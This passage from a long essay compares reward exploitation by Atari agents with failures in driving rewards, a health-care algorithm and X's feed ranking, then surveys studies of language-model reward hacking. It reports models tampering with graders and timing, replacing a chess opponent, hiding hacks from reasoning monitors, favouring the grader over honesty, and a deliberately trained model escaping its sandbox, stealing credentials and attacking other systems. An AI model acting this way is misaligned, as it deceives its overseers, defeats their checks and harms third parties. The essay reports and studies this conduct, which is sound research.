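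Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For eight of these, the designers explained how they had chosen their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used in the trials, and an agent that trains for longer may find a fault that the designers never saw. Atari researchers mostly used the game's points unchanged, so they had less opportunity to fit the reward to their agents.

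### Actions cannot reach beyond the game

An agent playing in an emulator cannot damage a joystick, but Keen's robot wore its joystick out. This surprised the team because people use these controllers for long periods without trouble. Javed and colleagues traced the problem to motor settings that made the robot move jerkily, and they solved it by making the movements smoother. To protect the motors, they also added a reflex that briefly switches off a motor when it draws too much current.

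The agent's learned behaviour did not cause this damage, but its reward gave it no direct reason to avoid damage. The reward came entirely from the game, so a gentle movement and a violent one earned the same reward if they had the same effect in the game. The engineers protected the joystick by changing the motor settings and left the reward unchanged. This was practical because they could see what was breaking and knew which movements to prevent.

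A car can affect far more than its own controls, and a designer has to think of each effect to include it in the reward. If the reward counts progress but not passenger comfort, for example, an agent has no reason to avoid harsh acceleration. Adding instructions about how to drive can create other faults. Knox and colleagues found such instructions in at least 13 of the 19 publications. One reward penalized lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver or a pedestrian.

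### Mistakes cost nothing, and the game restarts

An agent that loses an Atari game loses at most some points and has to restart. The Road Runner agent that learned to die at a precise moment could practise dying as often as it needed. A car on a public road cannot practise crashing, so deployed systems will probably discover exploits that need many failed attempts less often than game agents do. The exception is a system that trains in a simulator first, because it can crash there as often as it needs to.

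Free restarts also make it easy to set penalties far too low. Knox and colleagues checked published driving rewards for this problem by comparing two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could check gave the crash a higher total.

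They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the probability that the car arrives safely, the break-even point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a safe trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and driving halfway earns 50 before any penalty for crashing. If the penalty is 40, a trip that ends in a crash still earns 10, more than staying parked. If the penalty is 150, the crash trip earns −100, and driving breaks even with staying parked when half of all trips end in a crash. The crash trip would have to earn about −1,000,000 for driving to break even at one crash in 10,000 trips. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, as is usual in Atari, would make that impossible, because a crash could then subtract at most 1 point.

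By this test, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would have favoured driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimate such drivers do. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards. All nine came from research publications, so the results do not show what companies use in cars on public roads.

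One could defend a low penalty as a learning aid, since an agent that still drives badly might respond to a huge penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They also say designers should write down the true reward separately, so that a temporary learning aid does not become the final objective by accident.

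Researchers have few tools for catching such errors. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating rewards apart from the manual checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. It describes some of those checks as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Comparing a crash with a parked car is easy, but looking for every kind of bad behaviour that a reward might encourage is much harder.

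### Failure is visible within seconds

Anyone watching a burning boat circle a lagoon can tell that it is not racing, but no single decision by the health-care algorithm looked so obviously wrong. A patient who was not offered a nurse would not have known that a less sick patient with higher bills had been offered one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the pattern only by comparing thousands of patients' risk scores with their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

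Outside researchers can rarely make that comparison, because companies usually keep such algorithms private. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients. Without all three, they might have found a racial disparity but could only have guessed that predicting costs had caused it.

Checking more results does not help if the important one is missing. A hospital that checked only whether its predictions matched later costs would have been reassured. OpenAI was similarly reassured when its sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in tests that did not measure sycophancy. A game researcher who looks only at scores can make the same mistake, but can usually correct it by watching a recording.

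### The game does not change in response to the agent

The opponent in Pong follows the same rules in an agent's millionth game as in its first. But social network users change their behaviour in response to what they see, and the ranking algorithm then learns from the new behaviour.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for signs of such a cycle on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026). They compared the values that 715 US users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Posts expressing values the algorithm tended to promote matched users' values less well, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans,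 and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may help explain the mismatch. They made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. People sometimes reply because they disagree, and if the algorithm then shows them more posts they disagree with, they may reply to those too. Epstein and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but that researchers still need to test whether it is the cause.

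An experiment gives stronger evidence that ranking changes what people do later. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, but the researchers detected no effect on partisanship. The algorithm also led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off.

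Switching off the algorithm therefore does not restore the earlier feed the way a reset restores an Atari game. The lack of a true reset also makes the algorithm's effects harder to measure. Milli and colleagues used recent posts from followed accounts as their baseline, but acknowledge that earlier recommendations had probably influenced which accounts people followed. Their comparison may therefore miss some of the algorithm's long-term effects.

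Changes in the environment could also end some exploits. The Krull loop earns the same number of points every time, but a user who keeps seeing infuriating posts may eventually stop replying or leave the site. Games may therefore lead us to overestimate how long a simple exploit will keep working on people, and they don't show how those people will change in the meantime.

Even an environment that does not respond to an agent can differ from the one the agent trained in. Javed and colleagues moved trained agents to a second robot of the same design, and the agents did worse in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in the two games where the researchers let the agents keep learning on the new robot. The lower scores came from a loss of skill rather than a fault in the reward, but someone who saw only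 the scores could not tell which was the cause.

### The same test in a game and in realistic simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested faulty rewards in the Atari game River Raid and in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and the blood glucose of a person with diabetes. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one proxy. They trained agents on the proxy and measured them by the true reward, using neural networks that differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

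They distinguished three kinds of fault. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. In an *ontological* fault, it uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a *scope* fault, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

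| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks earn less true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used for commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
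| Epidemic | Health cost counted too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Smooth movement counted too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk used for financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The traffic task that rewarded average speed shows how a sudden drop can happen. The agent controlled cars joining a highway. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp so that the highway traffic could keep moving. For example, if one of 20 cars merges and all 20 travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If that car stops on the ramp instead and the other 19 speed up to 28, the average rises to 26.6, even though one car is stuck.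 Someone who tested only smaller networks would have seen no sign of this strategy.

In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated even when agents exploited the difference between them, so checking for correlation is not enough to rule out exploitation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. One detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time on a traffic task, but only 45.2% of the time on the epidemic task, slightly worse than chance.

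In the main test, larger networks earned less true reward with five of the seven proxies in the simulators, but with neither of the two in the game River Raid. In one version of the game, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy raised the score even though it had seemed opposed to it.

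This is weak evidence that games are safer, because only two of the nine proxies were for River Raid. If the five failures were spread at random among the nine, both River Raid proxies would avoid failure one time in six. River Raid also had problems. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell. Some agents in the survival version also exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued.

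The results also depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. The researchers counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment, but a patient who could easily afford insulin might consider it a success.

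### What games make measurable

Pan and colleagues could report their results only because they had written a true reward for every task. Games require less work because they already have a score that researchers can compare with a learned reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did with Hero. Researchers can also repeat a game experiment with new agents, but they can't go back and have a new agent treat a hospital's past patients.

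Obermeyer and colleagues found a second measure to compare with the algorithm's predictions, but they needed years of medical records and rare access to a commercial product. With a game, a student can make the same kind of comparison on an ordinary computer and publish everything needed to check it. This is a strong reason to keep using games to study how proxies fail, even though game scores differ from the rewards in deployed systems.

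The advantage depends on how researchers use the score. In CoastRunners the score was the proxy, and people had to watch the boat to see that it was not racing. In Hero researchers treated the score as the true objective and a learned reward as the proxy, so they could measure exactly how far the two diverged. They could do this only because they had agreed in advance that the score was what they wanted. The developers of the health-care algorithm had no agreed measure of need, and they went wrong in choosing one.

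## Do language-model agents exploit their rewards the way game agents did?

Language-model agents do exploit faulty scores, sometimes in ways that Atari researchers would recognize. But they know far more than game agents, can take many more kinds of action, and may carry the habit from one task to another. A language model becomes an agent when developers let it run commands, edit files and use other software to complete a task. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning on work that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The checking program, or *grader*, takes the place of the game score.

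The difference also shows in games that language models have played. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 collection of text adventure games, scoring points conflicted with ethical conduct, and a player could read what an action would do to other characters. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues had language models play chess, and models replaced the chess engine with a dummy program, as Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) note in *BAITBENCH*. To do the same in Pong, an Atari agent would have had to reprogram its opponent using only joystick inputs. A forum post, *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms*, adapted the chess scenario, added three others and tested five models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, exploited the scenarios most, often despite instructions not to.

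| | Game agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| How do they find a loophole? | By trial and error, often over millions of frames | Often in a single attempt, using what they already know |
| What can they change? | The state of the game | Files, tests, other computers and sometimes the grader |
| Can they state what users want? | No | Often |
| Do they disclose the exploit? | They have no means to | Often, but training can make them disclose less |
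| Does the habit spread? | Most agents play only one game | Sometimes, depending on the model |

### Finding a loophole without millions of tries

The Road Runner agent under human oversight played for about 16 million frames before it found a way around the blocking network, but language models can find a loophole the first time they see a task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one of its tests, in which o3 was told to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to finish almost instantly.

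METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. o3 reward-hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR's main suggested explanation for the difference is that the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. An Atari agent never sees the code that awards its points, so it has to discover the rules by playing.

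The boat in CoastRunners was trained on the score it exploited, whereas METR's scores only grade o3 after training, so o3's behaviour is evidence of what its earlier training had taught it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the cause in that earlier training in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, for which they built eight settings with loopholes. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a rating link, but it can raise its average by leaving the link out when a customer is angry. In another, one of the agent's task files is empty, and the grader checks only the format of each answer, so an invented answer in the right format passes.

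The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, only larger networks found the exploit of stopping cars on the ramp.

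A language model can get stuck in a loop without exploiting its reward. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini kept repeating a two-square loop even after noting it in its reasoning. But it averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1. GPT-5-mini was therefore not trading progress for points, and its loop looks more like the weak play in Road Runner. The training experiments in the same paper are better evidence of exploitation. Reinforcement learning raised smaller models' visible reward without improving the hidden measure of what the designers wanted, and sometimes made it worse. The models could already earn some reward when training began, and they settled on whatever earned it before trying anything safer.

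### From the joystick to the grader

Krakovna remarked that no agent on the list had gained control of its reward channel, and suggested this was probably because the agents of the time could do too little. Language-model agents can do more than move a joystick, since they work with files, which may include the grader.

In another of METR's tests, o3 replaced the program meant to evaluate its answers with one that always reported a perfect score. This is tampering in the strong sense that Skalse and colleagues describe. The survey by Wang and colleagues places such tampering with tests and tools at the highest of four levels of reward hacking, and verbosity and sycophancy at the lowest. METR was not training o3, however, so strictly speaking the model tampered with a score rather than a reward.

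The same kind of behaviour does occur during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote while training. In one excerpt, the model decides to make a program report success immediately for a particular input. Here the grader's result did count towards the reward, but the model was fooling the tests and did not alter the reward function.

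The clearest counterexample to Krakovna's remark comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made an unauthorized attack. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to faulty rewards can produce this behavior, but not how often ordinary training does.

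*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) summarizes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents looking for task solutions exploited weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, got past the barrier isolating them from the internet, and entered third parties' systems. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to incidents like this one. Krakovna's explanation has held up better than the observation it explained, because agents began to tamper with graders once their available actions allowed it.

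### Can the agent say what its users want?

METR contrasts language-model agents with the CoastRunners boat, whose network had no general knowledge of races or of what people intend when they play. The network therefore could not have recognized that it was exploiting the score. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes".

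An answer given afterwards does not establish what influenced the model when it acted. METR also considers that a model might treat its tests as puzzles in which unusual solutions are welcome. To check, METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the instructions presented the task as help for scientists whose research would have real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs, although METR admits that the scenario may have seemed contrived. Although people who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, METR knows of only one who exploited a task in a comparable way.

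Prasad and colleagues tested whether agents would leave an optional shortcut alone. They gave seven agents three kinds of prediction problem and asked them to improve their scores on a public test. They then used a hidden test to check whether the improvement was real. One kind of problem resembles predicting the power use of devices that each use a fixed amount more or less than their measurements suggest. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each one's fixed amount. The hidden test contains only new devices, so the lookup doesn't help.

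The lookup is like the opponent's paddle in Pong, a cue that works until someone changes the test. Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of runs across all three kinds of problem as relying on a shortcut. A third judge, from a model family not among the agents, classified 59.5% that way.

One could defend the agents in some of these runs, since they were told to raise the public score, and a statistician who expected to see the same devices again would use what was known about each one. That defence is weaker for the half of the runs whose instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, where the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. The warning's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to use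 a particular loophole helped substantially in their settings, so the value of a warning seems to depend on both the model and the task.

In the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always showed awareness of the shortcut. Agents that showed awareness did not always admit a fault, and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

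### Does the agent disclose the shortcut?

Researchers discovered what the Pinball agent was doing by studying heat maps and watching it play. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people another way to find exploits. METR reports that o3 openly described its exploits in its reasoning. METR also built a classifier to search for reward hacking in written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR read the cases the classifier scored highest and found that the reasoning was about exploiting the task.

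This evidence is useful only as long as training does not teach models to leave it out. Google found signs of this in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

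If the model began with 100 hacks, and the 26% increase in suspicious features means 26% more hacks, then undisclosed hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 and disclosed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only hacking words would have reported a large improvement while undisclosed hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from training, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which supports Google's view that training on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking words. Both runs were small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

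A penalty can also depend only on what an agent does, and not on what it writes. Shen built artificial workplace tasks in which an agent could earn more by breaking a stated rule, for example by using more of a shared service than it had permission to use. The reward in this example measured real work correctly and simply left out the permission. After training in which a quarter of the tasks offered such a conflict, a small model broke the rule for profit in 97.9% of attempts on one task. Shen then subtracted a penalty λ whenever the record of the agent's actions contained a violation. Following the rule becomes the best strategy when

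$$\lambda > V_{\text{violate}} - V_{\text{comply}}$$

where the two values are the highest rewards available with and without breaking the rule, before the penalty. On 32 new tasks, training with this penalty raised the share completed without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, and the agent did just as much real work.

Shen's software recorded every violation, which real monitors cannot do. If a monitor catches a violation with probability q and the penalty for a caught violation is λ, the average penalty per violation is only qλ. For example, if breaking the rule earns 0.9, following it earns 0.7 and λ is 1, the monitor has to catch more than a fifth of violations to make following the rule the better choice. If the agent finds a kind of violation that the monitor catches only one time in ten, breaking the rule becomes the better choice again. METR therefore recommends using monitors to find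 loopholes and then repairing the grader, without punishing the model each time a monitor catches it.

### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

The agent that found the extra-life loop in Krull played only Krull, so its habit could not spread to other games. A language model uses the same network for every task, and several experiments suggest that exploiting one grader can make it more likely to exploit another. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models were trained to exploit tasks where doing so caused minor harm. Their rate of exploiting tasks where it caused serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. However, all the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which makes it easier for the behavior to spread between them.

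Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding exploits also led to wider misbehaviour such as deception and sabotage of oversight. In a later experiment by Qi and colleagues, however, the model would do harmful things for reward within an episode, but apparently not for other reasons. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful route to a high reward, and they found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Standard alignment tests could therefore easily have missed its willingness to do harm for reward.

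Some models generalize reward exploitation from one task to another less readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers had unexpected difficulty getting models to exploit these problems through reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to apply what they learn about exploiting one coding problem to the next, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do so much more readily.

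### Models that side with their grader

A model that behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour might be trying to do what its developers want, or just whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

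The CoinRun agent's behavior had been ambiguous in the same way until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Højmark and colleagues instead changed a model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other stated the reverse. They used training documents because a model that read this information in its instructions might recognize a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

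The researchers used versions of o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if they had said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise in nearly 87% of cases even before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that honesty would be rewarded.

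In a separate set of coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also used documents to teach models about conflicts between authorities other than the grader, such as users and company leaders. The effect of those documents changed comparatively little over training, while the grader's influence tended to grow. This suggests that the growth was not simply due to later versions absorbing documents better.

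The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured their smallest increase, 32%, in a pair of Olmo 3 models. Olmo may have been trained less intensively or on tasks with fewer loopholes, but neither study establishes the reason.

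### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

CoinRun led to the advice to vary the training levels. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) complicates this advice. It describes mathematically which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is such a strategy.

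*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related idea, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is how strongly training favours the attempt. Suppose that 40% of attempts include reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.75, while the rest average 0.5. If training favours attempts in proportion to their reward, the covariance is 0.06 and the average reward is 0.6, so the trait's frequency rises by 10 percentage points, to 50%. This can happen even if the reward function has no term for the trait. But the paper also notes that a trait which no attempt displays cannot spread, however much reward it would earn. An Atari network cannot reason about its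 grader, so training cannot make such reasoning more common.

Training on more environments favors strategies that work in all of them, because a fixed budget leaves fewer attempts for each environment. Suppose a model gets 100,000 training attempts. In each environment, 1 attempt in 100 uses a trick that works only there, and in 1 in 1,000 the model reasons about what the grader will reward, which works everywhere. With a single environment, training reinforces the local trick about 1,000 times and grader reasoning about 100 times. With 1,000 environments, it reinforces each local trick about once, but grader reasoning still about 100 times in total. The two are equal at ten environments, or at 100 if grader reasoning is ten times rarer. This example ignores the fact that a strategy becomes more common as training rewards it. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more detailed toy model,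 finds a similar trade-off, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the environments must be for it to dominate.

The same arithmetic favours any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user asked. Varied training is therefore still likely to remove narrow habits like running to the right, but it is much less able to select between following the user and following the grader. In CoinRun, moving the coin made running to the right earn less than going for the coin. No training environment can similarly penalise reward-seeking in a model that predicts its grader correctly, because such a model does whatever the grader rewards. Reward-seeking earns the same as following the user if the grader is right in every environment, and more if the grader is wrong in some.

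METR nevertheless suggests that more training in following instructions, across more varied environments, might be enough to eliminate attempts to exploit automatically scored tasks. That remains possible, because the prediction is about which strategies training favours on average, not how strongly any particular model will respond. But the prediction does imply that the quality of the graders matters at least as much as the number of environments.

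### What the arcade games predicted

Several of these results would not have surprised someone who knew the Atari cases well. Shen's agent did more real work by ignoring a limit that its reward left out, much as the boat ignored the race. Prasad and colleagues needed a second test to expose a misleading score, as Delfosse and colleagues had when they hid the opponent in Pong. Patches also fail in similar ways. MIRI reports that after the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The Road Runner agent had similarly found an unguarded corner of the screen.

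Arcade games could not have produced the gap between 87% and 9% in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, because a DQN agent has no beliefs about its grader that an experimenter could change. They also could not have shown a model hiding its exploits from people who read its reasoning, or a habit learned on coding tasks leading to attacks on other people's computers.

METR's results show that an agent can understand what a task is for and still exploit its reward. When o3 exploited the graphics-chip task, it could say that the user had wanted something else. The games were misleading on this point. After CoastRunners, Clark and Amodei proposed giving agents something like common sense about what a game is for, and it was natural to think that an agent that understood racing would race.
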